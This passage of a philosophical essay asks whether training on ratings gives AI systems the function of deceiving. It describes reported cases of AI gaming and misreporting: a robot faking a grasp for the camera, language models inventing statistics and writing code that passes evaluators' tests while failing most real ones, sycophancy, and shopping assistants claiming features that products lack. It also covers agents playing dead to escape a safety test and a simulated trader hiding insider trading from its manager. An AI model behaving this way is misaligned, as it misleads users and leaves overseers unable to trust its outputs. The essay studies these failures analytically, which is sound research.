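Peter Park and co-authors defended a less demanding definition earlier, in their 2023 survey *AI Deception*, which shares its short title with the 2025 survey. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. This definition does not require literal beliefs or goals. Their examples include a poker program that bluffed people into folding, and AI agents that played dead to escape a safety test meant to eliminate variants that copied themselves too fast. They argue that the false beliefs in all these cases are hard to see as coincidental, because they are systematically related to some outcome that figured in the system's training or operation.

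This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that false beliefs without an intention behind them must be accidents, but the view that a deceiver needs an aim does not depend on that assumption. A bird's broken-wing display is not an accident, even if the bird has no idea what a predator believes. Similarly, a systematic connection with training may show that a system's misleading behaviour has a rationale without showing that the system aims to mislead.

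The survey also counts imitation as deception, as when a language model repeats the popular belief that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. Models do this systematically because they learned from text in which people said it. But training to predict text rewards the sentence for matching what people wrote, even if no reader believes it. In Sober's terms, there was selection of a misleading sentence but no selection for misleading anyone. The grasping robot is different, because its training rewarded the posture only when the evaluator mistook it for a grip.

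## How training on ratings can favour misleading behaviour

A policy with only two actions is enough to show how training on ratings could have produced the grasping robot's misleading posture. Such a policy can come to mislead people without receiving any information about them.

### A policy with two actions

Suppose that on each attempt a robot either tries to grasp an object or places its hand so that the object only looks grasped. Let p be the probability of the false grasp. A single adjustable parameter, t, sets it:

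p = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

When t is 0, p is 50 per cent, and a higher t means a higher p. An evaluator watches through one camera and rates each attempt between 0 and 1. The false grasp earns 0.9 on average because it nearly always looks right. The honest attempt earns only 0.5 because the robot is clumsy and often drops the object. The expected reward is

J = 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p)

and it changes with t at the rate

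dJ/dt = p(1 − p) × (0.9 − 0.5)

When p is 0.5, the rate is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. With a step size of 1, the first update moves t from 0 to 0.1 and p from 50 to 52.5 per cent. After ten steps p is about 72 per cent, and after 33 it is about 90 per cent.

A real training program does not have the average ratings, so it estimates the rate from single attempts. After a false grasp, it adds the rating times (1 − p) to t, and after an honest attempt, it subtracts the rating times p. At the start, a typical false grasp raises t by 0.45 and a typical honest attempt lowers it by 0.25. The robot does each half the time, so the average change is again +0.1.

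If the evaluator also has a camera that shows the scene from the side, the gap between hand and object is visible and the false grasp receives a rating of 0.1. The rate becomes 0.25 × (0.1 − 0.5), or −0.1, and 33 steps bring p down to about 10 per cent. The robot is the same in both cases. What the evaluator can see affects the update through the ratings, but it is never part of the policy's input. The evaluator's view therefore determines which habit the policy acquires, even though the policy has no sensitivity in action.

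The factor p(1 − p) measures how much the robot's behaviour varies. If the robot starts by making the false grasp only 1 per cent of the time, the rate is about 0.004, and p takes roughly 270 steps to reach 50 per cent. If the robot never makes the false grasp, the evaluator has no false grasps to rate and the habit cannot begin. Dennett concedes that natural selection only filters the variants that turn up, and the same is true of training on ratings.

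The second camera also lets researchers test whether training selected for misleading people, in Sober's sense. They can repeat the process with an evaluator who sees the truth, and check whether training still favours the behaviour. Many studies of trained systems report only that falsehoods became more common, which could happen for other reasons, for instance if evaluators liked long answers and long answers contained more errors.

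### The robot hand

The real robot came from research that OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes the method. People watch two short clips of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A program fits a reward model to these choices to predict what people would prefer, and reinforcement learning uses the predictions as the reward.

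The evaluators see very little of what the system does. OpenAI taught a simulated figure to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience. The reward model scored the attempts that nobody watched. If people cannot judge depth in a flat picture, a reward model fitted to their choices will probably give a high score to any picture in which the hand covers the object, and it will repeat this mistake in thousands of unwatched attempts.

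The researchers dealt with the false grasp by adding thick white lines to the scene, which served as their second camera by helping evaluators to estimate depth. They gave no figures for the ratings before and after, so the evidence is anecdotal. The case still passes the test informally, because they improved what the evaluators could see and, by their account, this addressed the problem.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a general definition of "deceptive inflation" for evaluators who see only part of what happens. A policy shows it, relative to a reference policy, if evaluators overestimate its value by more and also rate it higher. In the two-action example, suppose that a false grasp is worth 0 and an honest attempt is worth its rating of 0.5. As the probability of a false grasp, p, rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the average rating rises from 0.70 to 0.86 while the true value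 falls from 0.25 to 0.05, so the overestimate grows from 0.45 to 0.81.

The paper also proves that if the policy evaluators would score highest is not truly the best, then compared with the best policy it must show deceptive inflation, a fault called overjustification, or both. An overjustifying robot might really grasp the object but waste time turning it in front of the camera to prove it. The evaluator's limited view makes this robot perform worse, even though the robot misleads no one.

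### Evaluators who tried to catch mistakes

A written answer can look right in many more ways than a robot's grip can. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on ratings makes language models more convincing without making them more accurate. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the family of methods that includes the robot's training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could check whether people judged the model's work correctly.

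The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to people's general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model for programming. A pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

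They then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge the answers, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
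|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained question-answerer invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative, and it argued consistently for wrong answers where the original model had often contradicted itself. The trained programmer wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs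 (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness does not explain their mistakes.

Wen and colleagues call this "unintended sophistry". Unlike researchers in some earlier experiments, they did not tell the model to mislead people, train it on bad examples or build a reward that invited cheating. They suspected that their rewards were flawed, but the flaws were of a kind also found in ordinary training.

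As a control, which most such studies lack, the researchers also trained models on actual correctness, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. For the programming tasks, the control changed little except how thoroughly the programs were checked, because the full set of tests replaced the two simplest. The control for the questions is less clean, because a model rewarded only for choosing the right answer gains nothing from a good argument. Its arguments stayed so unconvincing that evaluators often said they were unsure. Some of the difference in acceptance may come from no longer rewarding persuasion at all, whether honest or not.

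The programming task had the cleaner control, but no person took part in its training. Two automatic tests supplied the reward, so strictly speaking the selection was for passing simple tests, and people were misled later because they rely on similar ones. The automatic reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the humans agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 respectively. Similarly, a hoverfly whose ancestors fooled one species of bird may fool another species with similar eyes. The reward models for the question task were more closely connected to people because they learned from human judgements, including mistaken ones. Together, the two tasks are good evidence of selection for misleading, though neither would be conclusive alone.

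### Satisfied customers and simulated voters

A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, to mean speech that is indifferent to truth. In one of its experiments, an assistant helps a shopper who wants a particular feature, such as support for 5G. The shopper can see only the prices. The researchers controlled the assistant's information about the cheapest product. In a third of 3,600 scenarios the product had the feature, in a third it lacked it, and in a third the assistant had no information either way.

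One study compared language models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. When a product lacked a feature, one model claimed the feature was there in 11.8 per cent of cases before training and 67.9 per cent after. When the model had no information about the feature, the figure rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. User satisfaction also rose, and more than 80 per cent of answers earned the top rating.

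This was probably not because the model had lost track of the facts. The researchers also asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave each answer as a measure of what it believed. After training, its claims to shoppers depended much less on these probabilities. It also paltered more, which means it misled people with statements that were literally true, for example by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering also did more damage after training, with the associated loss growing from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' measure of how well purchases served the shopper.

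By itself, this experiment shows only that falsehood and satisfaction rose together. The model also became more likely to say yes when yes was true, from 87.5 to 97.8 per cent of the time, so training may simply have favoured saying yes to everyone. A false yes presumably pleased people because they believed it. *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers and the source of the trained models, tests something close to this explanation. Its evaluators rated the advice after learning its simulated consequences, which let them see what the assistant could otherwise hide. Users fared better after this training than after training on immediate ratings, and their satisfaction stayed high. Hindsight may also have improved the advice in ways unrelated to honesty, but together the two papers make a fairly strong case that immediate ratings had selected for answers that misled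 shoppers.

The case is weaker in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), although its results sound more alarming. El and Zou trained two language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each read two competing messages and chose one. The first training method taught the writing model to produce messages like the one most of the audience preferred. The second also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

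El and Zou report that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6 per cent under the second method, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. In elections, Llama's disinformation rose from 5.08 to 6.41 per cent under both methods. Even after these increases, most of the messages contained no detected falsehoods.

More importantly, changes in falsehood often did not match changes in success. Under the first method, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products in 1.43 per cent of cases, up from 0.91, but brought almost no extra sales, winning only 50.08 per cent of contests against the untrained model's pitches. Under the second method, Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and education instead of by biography, disinformation in elections did not change on average, although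 misrepresentation in sales still rose.

The audience read only the messages, so it could not check their claims against the product descriptions or news articles behind them. In one example, a trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A customer who wanted silicone might well choose that pitch because of the false claim, but the experiment does not show that customers did. Human readers also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but this does not show that the false claims made the pitches more appealing. El and Zou could test this by repeating the training with an audience that sees the real product descriptions. *Moloch's Bargain* shows that training for popularity often brings more falsehood, but it leaves open how much of that falsehood training selected because it misled people.

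### Raters who agree and judges that are models

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, arrive at a formula much like the one for the two-action robot. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Let p be the probability that a model agrees before training, and let β be the strength of the training. When β is small,

change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

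The model becomes more sycophantic if the last bracket is positive and less sycophantic if it is negative. To see how often it is positive, the researchers used factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the formula predicts, choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

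Whether this is selection for misleading depends on why raters prefer agreement. A rater who shares the user's mistake approves of the false answer because it looks true, just as the robot's evaluator approved of the false grasp. But a rater may also know that the answer is false and prefer it because it is kinder to the user. The reward then doesn't depend on the rater believing anything false, though a user who later receives such an answer will be just as misinformed. Shapira and colleagues do not decide between these explanations. They conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person's misconceptions then affect the ratings. A comparison with independent raters would help to separate the two explanations.

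Developers often use another language model as the evaluator, which raises the question of whether a better judge would solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes training small judges to imitate a stronger model's scores, then training policies on the small judges' scores and having the stronger model mark the results. When the small judge scored without reasoning first, its scores for the policies kept rising but the stronger model's eventually fell, which revealed that the policies were exploiting the small judge. Policies trained with judges that reasoned first learned a systematic trick that also won high scores from the stronger model. On a public test of creative writing, with yet another model as judge, one small policy beat an established commercial model about 90 per cent of the time.

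This training favoured answers that got higher scores than they deserved. Whether a judge that is only a model can be misled, as a bird or a person can, depends on whether it has anything like beliefs. Either way, a second judge helps human evaluators only if it can detect what the first one missed, and here the stronger model shared a weakness with the judges that had learned from it.

### Systems without models of people

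One proposal for preventing AI systems from manipulating people is to build them without models of human preferences or behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urge researchers to put more effort into such systems. They imagine a system that designs public transport for a new city. If it has a model of what people approve of, its plan may suit the people who inspect it better than it suits passengers. If it models only transport, a plan that looks good is more likely to be good. They compare this with an exam, which measures students better when they have studied the subject than when they have studied past papers. They want the inspection to be an independent audit, in which the system's output depends as little as possible on how people will check it.

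The two-action robot has no model of people and no input through which it could learn about them, but training still fits it to its evaluator's blind spot. Suppose an onlooker thinks the evaluator is equally likely to have had one camera or two. Before training, the onlooker can learn nothing about this by watching the robot. After 33 training steps, the robot makes the false grasp about 90 per cent of the time if there was one camera and about 10 per cent if there were two. The onlooker now gains about 0.53 bits of information about what the evaluator could see from watching a single attempt. The ratings put that information into the robot's one parameter, so an audit by the same evaluator is no longer an independent check.

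Kumar and Garrabrant recognised a version of this problem, which they called "outer-loop optimisation". If developers inspect a system's output, reject what looks bad, change the system and try again, the process as a whole will favour outputs that fool the inspection. They considered this weaker, and so less worrying, than what happens when the system itself uses a model of people. That seems right for occasional inspection. But in training on ratings, the evaluator's judgement affects every update, and there may be many thousands of updates, so the pressure is constant even if the policy has no model of people.

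They could reply that their proposal already excludes such training, because they count a reward model, which is a learned model of human approval, as a human model. They also suggest replacing human feedback with feedback from a purely algorithmic and independent source. The two-action example therefore counts mainly against a narrower version of the proposal, in which developers remove information about people from a system's inputs but still let people rate what it does. An algorithmic source would have to be truly independent, however. Wen and colleagues used two simple, purely algorithmic tests, but chose them to match the way people check programs, and the resulting programs fooled people.

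All the language models in these studies had learned about people from human writing, but that doesn't settle whether they use this knowledge to track the particular person they are addressing. *Moloch's Bargain* allows a limited comparison between training writers with and without teaching them to predict their audience's comments. Adding this task made the writers somewhat more popular on average, but El and Zou found that the two methods had similar average effects on harmful content, so the extra training about the audience was not needed to produce it.

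Keeping knowledge of people out of a system could still limit the harm, since the two-action robot cannot look for a new trick when the first one fails. But to prevent even the first trick, a developer has to attend to what the evaluators can see, because removing information from the policy's input doesn't correct the evaluators' ratings.

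## Whether training gives a system purposes as evolution does

If natural selection gives a fly's bands the function of misleading birds, training on ratings may give a false grasp the function of misleading people. But gradient descent differs from natural selection in some ways that might affect whether it can give anything a function.

### The law of effect

Animals tend to repeat actions that bring a reward and to drop actions that don't. This is the law of effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed early in the twentieth century. Dennett, in an essay reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), argued that any adequate theory of intelligence must include some version of it. Psychology has to explain intelligence, so it cannot start by assuming it, for instance by imagining a clever little man who controls the brain. Darwin had shown how a process that understands nothing can produce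 good design, and Dennett thought the law of effect explained well-designed behaviour in the same way.

On this view, an animal starts with a large "population" of links between stimuli and responses, paired more or less at random. Rewards make some of these links more likely to recur, and the rest die out. The robot's training fits this description well. Each attempt at grasping is brief, but a high rating makes similar attempts more likely.

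Dennett also held that the two processes work together. Natural selection favoured animals that found food rewarding and injury unpleasant, so that, as he put it, death delegated part of its selective work to pain. Training on human preferences is similar, since people judge a few clips and a reward model fitted to their choices judges the rest. In both cases the substitute can favour things that the original process would not. Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no nourishment, and a reward model may give a high score to a hand that is holding nothing.

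The policy and the training program together learn by Dennett's standard, though one passage in his essay seems to count against the comparison with evolution. Dennett says there that a system is not learning as long as a programmer has to reach in and rewire it, and a training program rewires the policy after each batch of attempts. But his argument concerns where the information for the new design comes from. A programmer who already knows the solution can install it, whereas nobody gave the robot the idea of a false grasp. The robot produced the posture among its varied attempts, and the posture earned better ratings. When training stops, only the policy remains, and an earlier process has fixed its design. Dennett compares programs of that kind to creatures that run on instinct, so the finished robot is again comparable to the bird with the broken-wing display.

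Not all learning consists of trying out actions and keeping the ones that are rewarded. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) adds what he calls Humean creatures, after the philosopher David Hume, to Dennett's scheme. These animals learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. Even a nematode worm with 302 neurons can learn this way. The boundary between the two kinds of learning is not sharp, because an animal that presses a lever for food may be learning that the experience of pressing predicts food. Still, the distinction is useful for thinking about language models, whose training begins with predicting what comes next in a text.

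### One network and no population

Natural selection works on many organisms at once, some of which leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent usually changes a single network repeatedly, without eliminating competing networks. If a trait can have a function only because it did better than alternatives, this difference looks serious.

In training on ratings, however, the alternatives are responses, not networks. The two-action robot made more false grasps and fewer honest attempts because false grasps had a higher average rating, 0.9 compared with 0.5. If both had averaged 0.9, the robot's habits would have stayed the same on average, however much the evaluator liked false grasps. Dennett's population also consisted of responses within one animal. Elsewhere in the book, he imagines two chess programs that play each other all night and adjust the weights in their formulas for evaluating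 positions according to how well those formulas have done. By morning both play much better, though neither has reproduced.

Predicting text involves less trial and error. Suppose a model has read "She was stung by a" and gives the next word a 50 per cent chance of being "bee", 30 per cent "hornet" and 20 per cent "wasp". The text says "wasp". With a step size of 1, and treating each word's score as directly adjustable, the update changes the scores by

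wasp: 1 − 0.2 = +0.8  
bee: 0 − 0.5 = −0.5  
hornet: 0 − 0.3 = −0.3

The training program calculates all three changes from the word that a person wrote, without testing how anyone responds to "bee". The words compete for probability, but only their match with the text decides which one gains it.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference paper that opposes using etiological functions for AI, says that standard theories accept other histories besides natural selection, including learning from feedback that stabilises a trait. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, likewise note that on some prominent theories learning can be enough for a function without selection. This seems reasonable, since an etiological function is supposed to explain why something is there, and a history of feedback can do that whether or not anything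 died. But if any process that stabilises a thing could give it a function, functions would be everywhere. A stream deepens its bed, and the deeper bed draws more water, yet few people would say that the bed is there to carry the stream.

The case of the false grasp does not depend on how philosophers settle this question, because the grasp beat a rival through its effect on the evaluator. A stricter theory might exclude robots by requiring competition between organisms, but it would then also have to deny that an animal's learned habits can get functions from learning, which would be a serious drawback.

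In natural selection, a useless gene can spread because it sits close to a useful one on the same chromosome. Gradient descent has no such effect, because it adjusts each parameter according to that parameter's own influence on the loss. But one parameter usually affects many behaviours, so a change that improves one may alter others. A falsehood that becomes more common in training may therefore be a by-product, as the thumping of a heart is.

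### Running the history again

Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle which of two traits that always occur together it selected for. He said the answer depends on what would have happened if the traits had occurred separately. Developers can create that situation and observe the result by repeating a robot's training with a second camera, whereas nobody can repeat the evolution of hoverflies among birds that see through their disguise.

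The robot also counts against Fodor's idea that a selector's intentions would settle what was selected for. The evaluators had minds, and they meant to reward real grips. If their intentions settled the matter, training selected for grips. But that would not explain why the robot learned to hold nothing. The better explanation is that the ratings depended on how things looked from one angle. If this can be a fact about the robot's training when nobody intended it, a selector's lack of a mind does not by itself rule out similar facts about flies.

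Repeated training can also separate looking successful from being false, which go together in the robot's posture. Suppose the robot were more skilful, so that its honest attempts earned 0.95 on average from the evaluator with one camera. When it makes each choice half the time, the rate of change is now

0.25 × (0.9 − 0.95) = −0.0125

and the false grasp slowly becomes less common, although the evaluator is as easy to fool as before. Training favoured whatever looked most like a grip. For a clumsy robot, that was a false grasp. So the falsity was never an advantage in itself, but for that robot, with that evaluator, misleading was how the posture earned its rating. The hoverfly's bands are no different in this respect.

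Training can also leave a detailed record, which evolution seldom does. Dennett complained that the behaviourist B. F. Skinner explained new human behaviour by supposing that people must have been rewarded for something similar before. When a man who has never been robbed hands over his wallet at gunpoint, Skinner can only assume there were such rewards, because he has no record of them. Developers can store what a system did and how it scored, and save copies of its parameters during training. If a chatbot starts to invent statistics, they can look for the ratings that encouraged it, then resume training from a copy saved before the habit formed, with evaluators who check the figures.

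A single repetition would prove little, because chance affects which actions a system tries early on. Researchers would need several runs of each kind, which would be very expensive with the largest models. They would also have to change only what the evaluators know, which was hard to do in the language-model experiments.

### Reasons that came with the text

A language model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing before anyone rates its answers. That writing includes advertisements, excuses, fraudulent letters and novels about swindlers. Much of it is misleading, often deliberately.

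A scammer who writes a letter promising a share of a frozen fortune in return for a small advance payment chooses each sentence to win the reader's trust. If a model learns to write such letters by predicting text, its training does not depend on whether any reader lost money. Still, what readers believe explains why the sentences are written as they are. Similarly, a photocopy of a forged banknote may fool a shopkeeper because of the forger's skill, but the photocopier would have copied a shopping list just as accurately.

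So the reasons for a model's misleading sentence may lie with its human authors, and those reasons were not free-floating, at least at first, because somebody had them. Some tricks may have a longer history, in which people passed on the versions that brought in money without quite understanding why they worked. A language model inherits tricks that people have already tested on others, and in this it resembles what Dennett calls "Gregorian creatures". Godfrey-Smith describes these creatures as using language and other social tools to draw on the experience of many individuals, so that they need not test every option themselves.

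Training on ratings can give a new function to a habit that a model copied from human writing. Writers cite statistics partly because readers trust statistics, and the model learns the habit from their text. If evaluators then approve of answers with invented statistics, as they did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, training strengthens the habit because it misled those evaluators.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses "emergence misattribution" for the mistake of seeing a model deceive in a new situation and concluding that it developed the strategy independently. The strategy may have come from the training text or the prompt. Shkolnikov compares the model with a person who reads out a misleading script when a certain situation arises. The listener is deceived, but the strategy came from the script.

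To investigate where one strategy came from, Shkolnikov tested two language models, Gemma and Qwen, in a story about share trading. The model played Alpha, an automated trader that had acted on inside information and had to report to a manager, Amy. One version of the prompt gave only the role. Another added the aim of keeping the gains and said that the trade would be reversed if the report named a non-public source. The last version also supplied the tactic of telling Amy that the trade came from public analysis.

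Spelling out the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. It should have made little difference if the aim and circumstances had been enough to produce the tactic. The gap remained when the models reasoned first. It was about 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen when their reasoning was cut off before an answer appeared.

This is good evidence that the prompt can supply much of what looks like a model's own cunning. It is weaker evidence about whether the models could have thought of the tactic themselves, because the last prompt both described the tactic and told them to use it. A model might have thought of hiding the source but stayed honest until told to hide it. Shkolnikov accepts that the result does not show that models cannot derive deceptive strategies. The experiment also does not show where the remaining concealment came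 from, since the models had already been trained on text about people hiding things. Researchers could in principle train a model without such text, but it might still work out the tactic from other text about secrets and incentives.

Another of Shkolnikov's experiments offers weak evidence of imitation. Telling Gemma that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns increased concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains and by 3 points when it would forfeit them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. A trader who cared only about returns would have stopped concealing when it forfeited the gains, but a model playing a trader from stories might not. The evidence is weak because checks showed that the models did not represent the payoffs reliably, so they may have missed that concealment would forfeit the gains.

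The origin of a deception is important for explaining it, but does not settle who the deceiver is. Someone who learns a confidence trick from a novel and uses it on a neighbour has deceived the neighbour. Someone who reads out a false script escapes blame if they do not know it is false or do not care whether anyone believes it, but not merely because someone else wrote it. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit fits these cases, because it requires an intent to mislead but allows the objective to come from outside. Shkolnikov treats origin as a question about agency, meaning behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. Shkolnikov argues that no existing experiment has established agency from deceptive behaviour, because training and the prompt can already explain what the model does. But genes, upbringing and circumstances may explain what people do, and we still say that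 their aims are their own. An aim can have an outside cause and still belong to the system, so we need some other test of ownership.

### Whether training makes states about anything

A false grasp can have the function of misleading even if nothing inside the robot represents anything. But a strategic deceiver in Thormann's sense must represent the facts it misstates and what its target believes. Can training produce such representations?

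In the 2026 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that training can give a system purposes. They set two conditions for an internal state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. This is a form of teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain what a state represents by what it is for. For example, a state in a frog's brain represents flies if it helped earlier frogs to eat by carrying information about flies.

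A language model has had no direct contact with flies, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have had none with enriched uranium and can still think about it because others have told them about it. The condition about function is harder to meet. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also locates the difficulty here, since predicting the next word seems to give a model functions that concern only words. Coelho Mollo and Millière respond mainly by pointing to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Raters reward accurate answers, and accuracy depends on how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some internal states persist through this training because they carry information about the world. They add that a state can have content even if the system has no mind and doesn't understand language.

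If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a shopping assistant could have a state with the content that a phone lacks 5G while telling the customer the opposite. That would meet one of the conditions for lying. But their argument depends on what raters reward. Training on ratings gives states the function of tracking the facts only to the extent that raters know the facts. When raters cannot tell a true answer from a plausible one, training will preserve states that track what raters accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the contents may be partly "alien" and fail to line up with human concepts. A state might track which answers raters approve without distinguishing the true ones from the rest, and then it would be misleading to call the system either honest or a liar.

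*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, goes further in this direction. It argues that after training on text alone, a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their annotations of the model's outputs. A liar in Thormann's sense would then be hard to find, since the model would have states about what people think of the phone but none about the phone. Yet a manipulator needs only states about human beliefs. Such a system would resemble Michael, who had no opinion about the bridge he called safe. However, representing what people generally believe is different from representing what this customer believes, and fine-tuning on the judgements of many raters does not guarantee that a model will learn to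 represent the customer's beliefs.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training involves genuine selection but denies that it connects a model with the world. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the world itself corrects the frog. A language model gets a number from a rater who has read some text, and the model borrows whatever connection with the world the rater has. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who have brought a language model from Earth. They soon change how they use "outside", because outside is now a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps recommending a step outside for some fresh air until somebody trains it on new text.

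Even if Cojocariu is right about phones and fresh air, the argument is much weaker when applied to the raters themselves. Their approval is a fact about the world, and it affects training as directly as a bird's hesitation affects a population of flies. Cojocariu says that feedback selects for text that satisfies the evaluators. A system whose connection with everything else is secondhand could still have its own connection with the people who judge it. That would make it more plausible that the system has a function of misleading them than one of informing them.

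*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* rejects the premise, shared by the other papers, that training history gives a system's parts their functions. AI systems are artefacts, and on this view an artefact's function is what people design, deploy or use it to do. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even if its training rewarded something else. The system's parts get their functions from what they contribute to its function. The philosopher Hurshman had objected that engineers cannot give functions to parts they do not understand. The paper's counterexample is Roman concrete, which resists seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function because it helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

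On this view the false grasp is a malfunction, since people built the robot to pick things up. The etiological account implies that the posture did what training had favoured it for. The first description is useful for saying what went wrong, and the second for explaining why the fault is so well fitted to the camera. The Roman example implies that if a firm deploys a chatbot to sell as much as possible, and part of the network increases sales by giving customers false impressions, that part has the function of misleading customers even if nobody at the firm knows it exists.

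### When the selector is somebody

Dennett's "Mother Nature" is natural selection, which has no mind, but people direct the training of an AI system. Developers choose the reward, hire the evaluators, decide when to stop and usually hope to earn money from the result. If the system misleads people without itself being a deceiver, it is natural to look for a deceiver among the people who made it.

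If a swindler trains a chatbot on whichever messages persuade pensioners to transfer their savings, the swindler deceives the pensioners, even if the swindler never read the messages and could not explain why they work. A person can intend to deceive by whatever method works, and training is a way of finding that method.

A more common case is a company that rewards its chatbot for customer satisfaction, learns that the chatbot now invents product features, and continues because satisfaction is high. The company wants satisfied customers and would be just as pleased if the features existed, but much the same could be said of most liars. If the company knows that customers are satisfied because they believe something false, and keeps the chatbot running to keep them satisfied, it seems fair to call the company a deceiver. The traditional definition of deception may still exclude the company,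 because it distinguishes what people intend from what they merely foresee.

The researchers who built the grasping robot did not intend or foresee the false grasp. They wanted a robot that could hold things, and the false grasp fooled their own evaluators. It is better to say that they misjudged what their ratings measured than that they deceived anyone. If choosing the reward were enough to make someone a deceiver, they would have deceived themselves without even wishing to believe anything. Similarly, a carpenter who sells a ladder without noticing a cracked rung may have been careless but has not lied about it.

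Whether a developer was careless depends on what they could have known, and that has changed. In 2017, a robot that only appeared on camera to be doing its task was a surprise. Today, a developer who trains a chatbot on quick ratings can read several experiments in which such training made falsehoods more convincing. Failing to look for the problem is now harder to excuse, though it is still different from wanting customers to be wrong. Developers can therefore be responsible even when they have not deceived anyone.

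European law takes roughly this approach. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited companies from supplying or using AI systems that deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

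The words "or the effect" matter because a habit produced by training may have an effect that was nobody's objective. But "purposefully" seems to require a purpose, which raises the question of whose purpose counts. The Act's introductory recitals say that a provider need not have intended significant harm. They also say that it may not be possible to presume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control, but a habit learned in training is not outside the system. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices recognise that a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples, or because such techniques can game human feedback, and that the prohibition can apply even if no person intended the manipulation.

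The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. The grasping robot harmed nobody, and a shopping assistant that sells someone a phone without 5G probably wouldn't qualify either. A financial adviser trained on its clients' satisfaction might qualify if it persuaded them to make decisions that lost their savings. The company that supplied it could then have broken the law without deceiving anyone in the traditional sense.

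## How to tell whether a system tracks its target

A dog that wants to play in the garden may whine at the door until its owner, who thinks it needs the toilet, lets it out. Smith and colleagues use this case to explain conditioned deception. The dog has misled its owner, but it may have learned only that whining opens the door, or it may expect its owner to draw the wrong conclusion. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that is some evidence of a conditioned habit.

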